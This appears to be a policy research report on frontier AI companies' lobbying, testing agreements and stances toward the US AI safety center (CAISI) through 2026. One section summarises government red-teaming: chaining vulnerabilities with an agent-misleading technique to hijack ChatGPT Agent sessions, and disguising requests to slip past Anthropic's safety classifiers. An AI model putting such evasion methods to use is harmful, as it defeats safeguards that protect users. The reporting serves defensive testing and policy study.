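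Under OpenAI's heavily revised terms, the most capable models would have to undergo the center's evaluation before release, once the center had enough expertise and capacity. Developers would also have to undergo annual audits, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI took these requirements largely from laws or bills in California, New York and Illinois. It called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states would develop common rules and Congress would then adopt them nationwide. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework was in place.

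OpenAI therefore now proposed preemption as part of a general law rather than as a reward for individual companies that volunteered for testing. It also wrote that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors", which is hard to reconcile with the liability protections it had requested in October.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the center could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If the center missed a deadline set by law, even because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Altman made a similar case in person. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, he asked lawmakers for more money and more specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, but opposed any requirement for government approval before release. The blueprint makes testing compulsory and lets the developer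 decide only how to respond, although The Next Web presented Altman's visit as an effort to keep testing voluntary.

By 9 September OpenAI had moved further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and that Congress should act before it adjourned. Until Congress acted, he wanted states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar", and he endorsed four more California bills. One would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, a job he would have preferred to leave to the federal government.

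Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had described a request the company made to the state after security incidents involving its AI. Those incidents may also have made it harder for OpenAI to argue against regulation by California.

### Whether the center would become a shield

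Critics of the exchange thought OpenAI wanted to use voluntary testing to escape binding law. When federal law overrides state law, it usually replaces the state rule with a federal one. In March 2025 there was effectively no federal AI law to do this, according to The Verge Today's *Openai trump proposal regulation*. A company could therefore have avoided a state's safety requirements by entering a federal programme that had none.

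The letter to Newsom drew the same objection. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the Substack writer nomadsvagabonds called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI was choosing the regime that would demand least of it. The criticism is harsh but fits the letter, in which a developer complies by signing an agreement. Lehane does not address what the developer must do after signing.

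OpenAI replied that one expert federal body would make people safer than many state regimes would. Lehane (2026) gave the fullest version of this argument in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He argued that states should not have to manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have better resources, have access to classified systems and can work closely with developers. He also thought that a patchwork of state laws would confuse consumers and divert money that companies, especially small ones, could spend on safety.

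The argument is convincing on testing. Few states could recruit people who understand both advanced AI and biological weapons, and having all 50 test the same unreleased model would be wasteful and might increase the risk of a leak. Offering relief from state laws could also have brought in developers that had no testing agreement, such as Meta and xAI.

But state laws also require disclosure, and California doesn't need classified intelligence to make a company publish its safety plans or report an accident. The center could not require either, so in 2025 its expertise was a poor reason to override a disclosure law. OpenAI largely conceded this in the blueprint by asking Congress to adopt the states' disclosure and reporting rules before overriding them.

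The compulsory version addresses much of the original criticism, but leaves a problem of timing. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on the blueprint, Khan (2026) noted that Congress could preempt state laws at once, while the center would need years to develop its methods. There is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers that OpenAI wanted the center to assess, such as loss of control over a model. The state laws could therefore be gone before the federal system could work. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the framework "in place", but did not specify how complete the framework had to be.

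Khan also observed that developers could release their models if the center ran out of time, so the evaluation would constrain them only as far as the center had the capacity to carry it out. The plan therefore depends on the funding OpenAI requested. In November 2026 the center had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. Under OpenAI's rules, such a center would probably miss many deadlines, and Congress could leave it in that condition after preempting state laws.

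OpenAI's support for state laws in the meantime makes it harder to describe the company as simply trying to avoid regulation. But its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that was working to preempt state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out the contrast six days after Lehane's September post.

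## Lobbying records and the bills in Congress

Microsoft reported lobbying on "Authorization and Funding for the US AI Safety Institute" in the first two quarters of 2025. No other frontier developer seems to have named the institute in a lobbying disclosure that year. Anthropic came closest, listing NIST in three quarters and the spending bill that funds it in two.

These entries do not look like a response to the threatened layoffs. Microsoft had already reported lobbying on the institute's funding in late 2024, and Anthropic's entries could be about other parts of the Commerce Department. Nobody seems to have reported that a developer privately asked Lutnick or the White House to save the institute. Some may have done so without it appearing in their filings, because the law lets companies leave out almost everything that would reveal such a request.

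### What companies have to disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report every quarter. A company with its own lobbyists reports its spending to the nearest $10,000, the lobbyists' names, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. It does not have to disclose which side it took, which officials it met or what it told them.

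Companies also bundle several subjects into one entry. The Substack writer cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, gives the example of a lobbying firm that Microsoft paid $60,000 in late 2024. The firm listed AI, cloud computing, supply-chain security, privacy and government surveillance together, so readers can't tell how hard its lobbyists pressed each one. Keyword searches are unreliable too, because "safety" can refer to protecting children online as well as to the dangers of AI.

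Some contacts do not appear in lobbying reports. The Lobbying Disclosure Act counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a company need not name a chief executive who called Lutnick once about the institute. Most companies include the cost of executives' lobbying in their totals. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* alleges that Google stopped doing so in 2020, when it moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary. The Act also exempts testimony to Congress and replies to public requests for comment, so the companies did not have to report their submissions on the AI Action Plan.

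OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 is a good example of how little a company can disclose. OpenAI spent $890,000 and named four lobbyists. This is everything it reported about their work:

| Area | Subjects | Contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Computer industry | "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" | House, Senate, White House |
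| Copyright | "Artificial intelligence, copyright" | House, Senate |
| Science and technology | "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy" | House, Senate, White House, Commerce, Labor |

According to its lobbying form, OpenAI's lobbyists talked to someone at the Commerce Department about at least one of four very broad subjects. They could have discussed the center, chip exports or data centers. On 27 October, in the same quarter, OpenAI asked the White House science office in writing to give the center more staff. Its lobbyists may have made the same request to Commerce or never raised it, and the form would be identical in either case.

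### Microsoft's entry on the institute

Microsoft's entry is unusually specific because it mentions "authorization", meaning a law establishing the institute, which the company had requested in the joint letter of October 2024. The form does not give Microsoft's position, but Brad Smith's written answers to the Senate indicate that the company was almost certainly lobbying for the institute.

Microsoft's lobbying on funding for the institute is weaker evidence of a response to the cuts because it predates them. Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying records, lists the funding among Microsoft's subjects in the fourth quarter of 2024. The full entry appears in the text of Microsoft's first-quarter 2025 filing published by Quiver Quantitative, a financial data company, and again in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second quarter. Microsoft did not add anything about layoffs,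 probationary employees or the new name.

The company may have copied the entry from one quarter to the next. Its second-quarter form also lists the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020, and gives the NO FAKES Act a bill number from the previous Congress. If the company was carrying old entries forward, it could have lobbied heavily on the institute in late 2024 and very little in spring 2025.

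Microsoft's second-quarter form also shows how hard it is to tell which agency was lobbied on which subject. The institute is one of 38 entries under "computer industry", for which Microsoft named 12 lobbyists and 25 federal agencies and offices, from the Commerce Department to the Postal Service. Microsoft listed NIST separately only under "science", where the institute does not appear. Only Congress could authorise the institute, so at least some of the lobbying on it was probably directed at Congress, although the threat in February came from the administration.

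Microsoft had probably dropped the institute from its lobbying filings by the third quarter of 2025. Congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing* does not identify the company, but its wording matches Microsoft's almost line by line. It no longer lists the institute or the CREATE AI Act, and a new entry reads only "AI Legislation". It also corrects the number of the NO FAKES Act and adds numbers for two other bills, so Microsoft seems to have been tidying its list. The company may have kept lobbying for the center under the vaguer heading. The text of its filing for the first quarter of 2026, published by Quiver Quantitative, does not mention the center either.

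### Anthropic's entries on NIST

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second quarter lists "issues relating to" NIST in the same entry as "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Governance" and a national computing resource for researchers. It separately lists the annual appropriations bill for Commerce, Justice and science, which funds NIST. Anthropic's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House and its science office, and the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Lutnick, renamed the institute during that quarter.

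But the appropriations bill also funds the enforcement of export controls, for which Anthropic had requested more money in March, and the second-quarter form also lists export controls. The appropriations entry could refer to enforcement, the institute or both.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter still lists NIST but no longer lists the appropriations bill. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter lists both. Anthropic did not name the center in any of the three quarters, but in July it publicly urged the administration to "continue to invest in CAISI", so the omission is weak evidence that the company did not support the center.

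Anthropic's list no longer included NIST in the first quarter of 2026, when the company was in a dispute with the Defense Department and its lobbyists reported no contact with Commerce. Anthropic (2026) reported lobbying on the government's 2027 budget that quarter and named four parts of it: the Census Bureau, the Food and Drug Administration, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and an Energy Department programme called the Genesis Mission. If extra money for the center had been a priority that winter, Anthropic would probably have listed it there. However, the company also reported lobbying on AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could include the center.

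### The other five companies

The science section of Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 names more than a dozen bills, including the CREATE AI Act, the TEST AI Act and a bill on American leadership in technical standards. It does not mention NIST, the institute or the center, and this omission is more meaningful because Google's filings are detailed. Google reported contacting only the House and Senate on these subjects, not the Commerce Department.

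Legis1 lists four bills for OpenAI's third quarter, on election deepfakes, transparency about AI models, AI accountability and digital replicas, and does not connect any of them with the center. It also lists $600,000 for the law firm DLA Piper's work on "AI safety". This is the item in OpenAI's lobbying records that most suggests lobbying about the center, but "AI safety" could refer to any safety law.

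The evidence on Meta and Amazon comes from press summaries of their filings. In April, Axios (2025) listed content policy, encryption, children's safety, AI and immigration among Meta's lobbying subjects. In July, Axios (2025) listed AI among Amazon's, alongside satellites, music licensing and telehealth. The summaries do not mention the institute for either company, but the filings may, because the roundups left out relevant details for other companies. The April roundup gave Microsoft's spending without mentioning its entry on the institute, and the July one left NIST out of Anthropic's subjects. Neither roundup includes xAI.

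| Company | Mentions of the institute, NIST or their funding | Spending, first and second quarters of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Institute: last quarter of 2024, first two of 2025 | $2.4 million; second quarter not known |
| Anthropic | NIST: second, third and fourth quarters of 2025. Appropriations bill: second and fourth | $360,000; $910,000 |
| Google | None in its science entries for the fourth quarter | $3 million; $3.2 million |
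| OpenAI | None in the fourth quarter; none in a summary of the third | $560,000; $620,000, plus $150,000 by its nonprofit |
| Meta | None in press summaries | $8 million; $5.8 million |
| Amazon | None in press summaries | $4.3 million; $4.5 million |
| xAI | No filing found | |

Mentions of the institute or NIST in lobbying records did not clearly rise after February 2025. Microsoft's entry stayed the same and then disappeared. Anthropic's references to NIST in the second quarter may have been new or carried over from earlier filings. Its lobbying spending more than doubled that quarter, but Axios linked the spending to the AI provisions of Trump's budget bill, competition with China and export controls.

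### Reports of private contact

The best evidence that companies talked to the administration is in their lobbying disclosures, because the law requires them. Microsoft and Anthropic both reported contact with the Commerce Department and the White House in the spring of 2025. The disclosures are strong evidence that conversations took place, but only weak evidence that the institute came up. Microsoft's disclosure is slightly better evidence that it did, since the form mentions the institute on the same page as the list of agencies.

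Brad Carson said that "industry groups" had helped to keep the institute's mission alive, which is moderate evidence that somebody in the industry lobbied for it. It is very weak evidence about any particular developer, since he did not name a company or describe a meeting.

Later reports give more detail about companies' contact with government, but they cover a period after the danger to the institute had passed. Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the company's lobbying subjects included AI safety standards. Sam Altman asked lawmakers in person that June to fund the center. Neither report shows what the companies did in February 2025.

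Reporters found out about some of Anthropic's private lobbying in the spring of 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* describes staffers who were annoyed with the company. A large private campaign for the institute might have leaked the same way. But people tend to complain to reporters about lobbying that irritates them, and a quiet request to keep a small technical office would probably have irritated nobody, especially if Lutnick was already inclined to keep it.

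A former senior Commerce official told Axios in February that losing the institute would hurt Lutnick himself, because it gave him a "seat at the table" on the largest questions about AI. This was a good argument for company lobbyists to make to him privately, though no one has reported that any did.

These records contain no evidence that most companies lobbied for the institute, but that doesn't establish that they didn't. Better evidence would be a filing that checked the box for no lobbying that quarter, or one that listed contact with Congress but not with agencies. Google's science entries for late 2025 come close, since its lobbyists reported no contact with Commerce. But that quarter began about seven months after the threatened layoffs, and if the arrangement that Campaign for Accountability described was still in place, the filing would not have included a call from a Google executive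 to Lutnick anyway.

### The $10 million ceiling

In January 2024, Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young asked the appropriations committees for $10 million to establish the institute, according to Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). Congress agreed, and the amount has hardly changed since. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided "up to" $10 million, so the full amount is not guaranteed. Meta spent nearly $10 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2025.

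Congress kept the center's funding at the same figure after the change of administration. But inflation reduced the money's value, and Lutnick's mandate had given the center new tasks.

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported more investment in NIST or the center at some point between March 2025 and June 2026. Their filings do not show how hard they pressed the appropriators, who decide the amount. An appropriations bill covers thousands of other items, so a company that lists one in a filing discloses very little about what it lobbied for.

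### Obernolte's bill

The center still had no legal basis of its own in 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had promised a successor to H.R. 9497. The House Science Committee unanimously approved his new bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials CAISI. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the existing ceiling, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could choose a smaller amount.

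Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the work the bill would give the center. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill, and promised to work with the sponsors. The same day, the committee approved bills that would give NIST several other AI tasks, such as tracking flaws in AI systems and developing voluntary resources for documenting models.

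Roll Call does not report any company's position on the bill, and none of the seven developers seems to have publicly endorsed or opposed it by name. In 2024, the committee listed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as supporters of H.R. 9497. Those three companies may have backed the new bill less publicly, or perhaps nobody thought to publish a list of supporters for a bill that faced no opposition in committee.

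The evidence is clearest for OpenAI, which probably supported the bill's main purpose, judging by the blueprint it published three weeks before the vote. OpenAI also wanted compulsory testing and preemption, but neither was among the provisions Roll Call described. Anthropic lobbied both houses on AI safety standards that quarter, and that lobbying may have included the bill. The best evidence for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon is still their support for codification in October 2024. xAI's position is unknown.

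Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were also drafting a wider AI framework that would combine codification of the center with preemption of many state AI laws and rules on the safety of frontier models. Companies had much more at stake in preemption than in the center's legal status. A developer that lobbied for the framework might care about the center, or might accept it in exchange for relief from state laws, and its disclosure would not show which.

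By early December 2026 the center's bill had not become law, and there was no sign of a vote by the full House. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that Congress has not passed by then expire, so supporters would have to introduce this one again. The effort to write the center into law may survive the change of majority, since both parties voted for it in committee. Supporters would still have to settle how much money the center gets and whether to tie the bill to preemption, and Trump would have to sign it.

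## What the companies did: testing, agreements and hiring

OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving the institute access to their models in 2025, before and after the threatened layoffs and the renaming. In September they published accounts of the weaknesses its testers had found. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the renamed center in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted new terms by then. Meta and Amazon seem not to have signed a testing agreement.

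Testing requires more of a company than signing a letter. The company has to give outsiders an unreleased product, sometimes with the protections switched off, and assign engineers to help them attack it. But it also gets free expert advice and goodwill in Washington, so it could be cooperating out of self-interest as easily as out of support for the institute.

### Testing through the cuts and the renaming

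Most of the evidence is in system cards, the reports on abilities and testing that developers publish with new models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, within days of the first reports of mass dismissals at NIST. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the American and British institutes had tested the model before release, under voluntary memoranda, and that it had used their analysis in deciding what level of safeguards the model needed. So the US institute was contributing to a company's safety decisions at about the time the administration was considering dismissing nearly all its staff.

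Much of that testing probably took place before anyone outside government knew about the planned dismissals. The testing of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April, is better evidence of what a company did afterwards. OpenAI gave the institute early access to both models to test their abilities in cybersecurity and biology. In May, Anthropic reported joint testing of Claude Opus 4 by the two institutes and promised them a minimally redacted copy of its report on the model's capabilities.

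OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, in July, six weeks after Lutnick renamed the institute. The renamed center and its British counterpart both had early access to it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

| Model, 2025 | American institute or center | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | Tests before release, in the areas Anthropic's safety policy covers | The same |
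| o3 and o4-mini, April | Cybersecurity and biology | Cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, autonomy, an early version of the safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4, May | Joint tests on weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy | Joint tests |
| ChatGPT Agent, July | Early access, then attacks on the released product | Attacks on its biological safeguards |
| GPT-5, August | No specific test in OpenAI's September account | Attacks on its biological safeguards |
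| Claude Opus 4.1, August | No new tests of the model's capabilities; tests of its safeguards | The same |

The release of Claude Opus 4.1 looks like an interruption in government testing. Anthropic wrote that it had not conducted new evaluations with government partners before release because the model was only slightly better than Opus 4. The reason is believable, since Anthropic also skipped its own expert red-teaming and trials with human participants and relied on automated tests. It later wrote that both institutes had tested the model's protective software before release. Still, the decision was Anthropic's, because the center could not have required a new evaluation.

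The American institute's tests of o3 and o4-mini were narrower than the British ones, which also covered autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself. Lutnick's omission of autonomy from the center's list of risks cannot explain the difference in April, because he didn't announce that list until June. The two institutes may have divided the work, or the British one may have had more people available.

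System cards show that the institute had access, but include little about what it found. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini includes detailed results from three private testers: METR, a research nonprofit, and the firms Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Pattern Labs, for example, reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges and none of the four hardest. The card gives only the subjects of the government institutes' tests. OpenAI said in a summer survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". Findings about weapons may be too sensitive to publish, but without them readers cannot judge how thorough the testing was.

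The cards also cover only part of the cooperation. According to NIST, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased advanced models. That is an average of about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. The expected layoffs did not happen, and the uncertainty about them and the change of name evidently did not stop the work for long.

The other five companies had no announced testing agreement with the institute in 2025. Microsoft was one of them, although it lobbied on the institute's funding and told the Senate that it supported the center's work. It relied heavily on OpenAI's models that year, so it may have had few of its own to submit. xAI's practice differed most from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Transformer reported that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 in July without publishing a system card or safety-testing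 results.

### The joint work of September 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of the work on 12 September, but differed in how clearly they identified the American center's role.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the two governments' work separately. The center used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version to look for security flaws. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. At first its team thought OpenAI's other protections made these vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a technique for misleading AI agents, and the attack worked in about half its attempts. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer session the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

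OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. The center's testers had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

The British institute instead tested the safeguards that are supposed to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. Starting in May, it attacked successive versions as OpenAI strengthened them, and the teams met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product or retrain parts of its monitoring system. OpenAI pointed out that the testers had information and privileges that a real attacker would lack, including exemption from its account bans.

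Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, software meant to detect and block attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Government testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests or mislead the classifiers. Anthropic says it patched some of the weaknesses and used other findings to improve detection. One attack exposed a general weakness that a single patch would not have removed, so Anthropic redesigned the whole safeguard system. The testers also built an automated system to refine their attacks, and Anthropic was still using one of the resulting attacks to improve its defences.

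Anthropic gave the testers both unprotected and fully protected models, internal documents on the design of the safeguards, and the scores that the classifiers assigned to each attempt. The teams were in contact every day at critical times.

However, Anthropic credits almost all the findings to "government red-teamers" or to both institutes together. The British institute had a much larger budget and may have done most of the work. The OpenAI account is therefore better evidence of what the American center could do, though it covers the security of one product rather than catastrophic misuse, which had been the center's main concern.

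The governments' statements add very little to the companies' accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published two weeks later, refers readers to the companies for the findings. Nobody outside the partnership seems to have checked the repairs, and everyone in it had a reason to describe it as a success. The discoveries are easy to believe, though, because a company gains little by inventing a flaw in its own product.

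### Why the companies publicised it

The timing may have been unrelated to the new name. The center tested attacks on ChatGPT Agent in July, and the British tests of GPT-5 continued until its release in August. Companies normally fix a vulnerability before describing it, so September was about the earliest they could have published a full account.

Even so, three organisations published on the same day, which must have taken some planning. Anthropic thanked the technical teams and urged more companies to work with them. OpenAI called the partnerships "promising models for the field". Their praise was useful publicity for a small office that had nearly lost its staff that winter, and it gave the administration evidence that the center could help American companies. Both companies wrote mostly about "security", the word the administration preferred, and neither mentioned the threatened layoffs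 or the renaming.

NIST used the publicity to credit the Trump administration with the work, as the companies may have hoped. It said Trump had assigned the work to the center through the AI Action Plan, which he had released only in July. In the same paragraph, it acknowledged that the center had been assisting developers "for the last year", so the work began under the Biden administration.

The companies had commercial reasons too. OpenAI wrote that the work led to stronger safeguards and more "adoption of AI", and a customer nervous about letting an AI agent use its accounts may be reassured that government experts have tested the agent by attacking it. OpenAI also had a political reason. Governor Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, and a favorable account of federal testing supported Lehane's request that California count a federal testing agreement as compliant. However, OpenAI's post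 does not mention California, and Anthropic published its own account although it had not made that request.

### The consortium's revised terms

While this testing continued, NIST was changing the terms for outside organisations doing research with the institute. Biometric Update reported that the consortium's March 2025 agreement no longer mentioned safety or fairness, and later events make this report credible. Lutnick dropped most of the same subjects from the center's mandate in June, and in late May 2026 NIST gave the consortium a new name and new goals. According to The National (2026), it would concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. NIST said the change would help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan.

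OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all joined the consortium, which started in 2024 with about 200 members. None of them is known to have objected to either change. Objecting would have gained them little. The consortium's agreement covered members' research with the institute, while OpenAI and Anthropic submitted their models for testing under separate memoranda. They could still study safety in their own laboratories and write about it in their system cards, as they did that April and May.

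University researchers and advocacy groups in the consortium had more to lose than the companies, since some of them worked on fairness and had no other channel to NIST. The companies' silence is stronger evidence that they were indifferent to the fairness work than that they were indifferent to testing.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release and do related research. It added that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

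NIST seems not to have published the agreements themselves, so the changes are visible only in how it described them:

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with revised terms for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Stated aim | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | National security, and an understanding of how AI in different countries compares |
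| Advice to companies | "Potential safety improvements", in collaboration with the British institute | "Voluntary product improvements", with no mention of the British institute |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |

The disappearance of the word "safety" is weak evidence that the tests changed, because press officers choose words to suit an administration. But NIST had promised in 2024 to look at "a range of risk areas", which could have included almost anything, while the 2026 announcement refers repeatedly to national security. The renegotiated terms may therefore have excluded some work that OpenAI and Anthropic had originally agreed to, and neither company seems to have complained.

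The move into classified testing was probably the most important change. Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for something like it, and Lutnick's 2025 mandate had left it out. NIST also said that developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that experts from other agencies could take part in the tests. The center became more useful to the companies in these respects, and probably more demanding of them.

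The political context makes the three newcomers' motives harder to judge. The day before the announcement, there were reports that the administration was considering closer oversight of AI, possibly including government clearance of new models before release. Axios described this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier enthusiasm for innovation without guardrails. A company that expected compulsory testing had good reason to join voluntary testing first. The reports cannot have prompted the agreements, which must have taken more than a day to negotiate, but the companies may have known what officials were discussing.

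Google's agreement fits the position it took more than a year earlier, when it argued in its March 2025 filing for testing by a company's home government. Microsoft's agreement also fits what Brad Smith told the Senate. xAI had no such history of support, so its decision to sign is the best evidence that by 2026 a frontier developer could find the center worth working with for reasons other than loyalty to the old institute.

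### Support or self-interest

The center's work on ChatGPT Agent benefited OpenAI directly by finding a serious flaw before any attacker is known to have used it. OpenAI already hired private firms for similar work. A company can welcome free security testing without caring much whether the office that provides it survives.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had access to the better-funded British institute and to private testers, so free testing does not explain why they kept working with the American center. The center could offer knowledge from US intelligence and weapons experts, and a direct connection to the government that might one day regulate the companies. Both are reasons to want a competent American government tester.

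The amount of access is also evidence that the companies wanted real tests. A developer that wanted only a government endorsement would have been unwise to share unprotected models and internal documents, because officials were likely to find something embarrassing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes the help they requested and then published some of the failures, though the companies chose which failures to describe and waited until they had dealt with the most serious ones.

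Anthropic's cooperation is the hardest to explain as simple convenience. Early in 2026 it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Its agreement with the center was still in force in May. Anthropic probably both believed in the center's work and was glad to keep one good relationship with a government that was otherwise treating it as a threat.

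The agreements are voluntary, and no company is publicly known to have delayed a release because of the center's findings, so it is unclear what a company would do if the center advised it not to release an important model. The companies' conduct is therefore good evidence that they wanted a capable tester with no power over them. It only weakly suggests that they would accept one with more authority, and OpenAI's 2026 proposal of compulsory testing is better evidence on that question.

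### Staff moving between the companies and the center

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. The institute tested Anthropic's models while she ran it, which could raise suspicion that she went easy on a future employer, but no one has produced evidence that she did. She resigned two weeks before the layoffs were reported, so Anthropic did not hire her away from an office it was supposed to be defending. Her background was in law, economic policy and financial technology, and her new job concerns the benefits of AI, not lobbying. Her hiring suggests that Anthropic values her, but it is weaker evidence that the company tried to help the institute.

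In April 2026 the Commerce Department recruited from the companies, choosing Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the center. He was well qualified to run a testing office, having helped create MMLU, one of the most widely used tests of language models. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

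*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell wrote that Burns was still going through the hiring process, while Axios reported that he had been in the job for four days. The Hill reported that the White House had pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic, according to *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026).

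The Hill's explanation is probably right, since the department was replacing a former Anthropic employee during the administration's fight with Anthropic, but the department has not confirmed it. Neither Mitchell nor Axios quotes a reaction from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic had little to gain from defending Burns publicly, because that would have strengthened the impression that he was loyal to the company.

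The episode probably hurt the center more than either company. Few people know how to test frontier models, and those who do tend to have worked for the companies that build the models. If a past job at one developer can disqualify a candidate, the center has fewer people to choose from, and eligible candidates may hesitate to give up a much larger salary. A tester with no recent industry ties would be more independent but might take longer to understand the systems.

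### The center in late 2026

Fall resigned in July, about three months after his selection, and the department gave no reason. The Hill reported that the position had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting director, a Commerce spokesperson said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He still held both jobs in November.

When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS. The project seemed to suit the center, since cybersecurity was the first risk on Lutnick's list for the center and it had already looked for vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent.

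The center then stopped publishing its research, which had included an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped, ABC News reported in November. The center has not publicly explained why. The cause could be a political decision, the lack of a permanent director, or a shift to classified work.

Technical work continued. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions for measuring how much a model helps a novice with work that could be either useful or dangerous. Scale had developed it with the center under a research partnership announced in February 2025, the month of the threatened layoffs. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says that the government chose the subject and that Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier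 models. The models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. The result is useful, but the company that published it sells AI testing to governments.

By November the center, renamed again as CAISSI, had a more serious problem with its independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics worried that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

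No developer appears to have objected publicly to the missing reports or the new reporting line. OpenAI had the clearest grounds to object, because it had asked for annual reports from the center and a director who answered to a Cabinet-level official. In July 2026, the month the center lost its second director of the year, OpenAI described the center as a potential source of "durable" federal expertise. It used that argument to ask for a stronger center, and its request for more funding is the only company intervention the Associated Press mentions.

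A center that publishes nothing spares the companies embarrassment, because its findings about their models stay private unless the companies disclose them. But it is also less useful to them for reassuring others. Google's plan for other countries to accept American test results depends on foreign governments trusting the testers, and few will if they suspect the White House can edit the findings.
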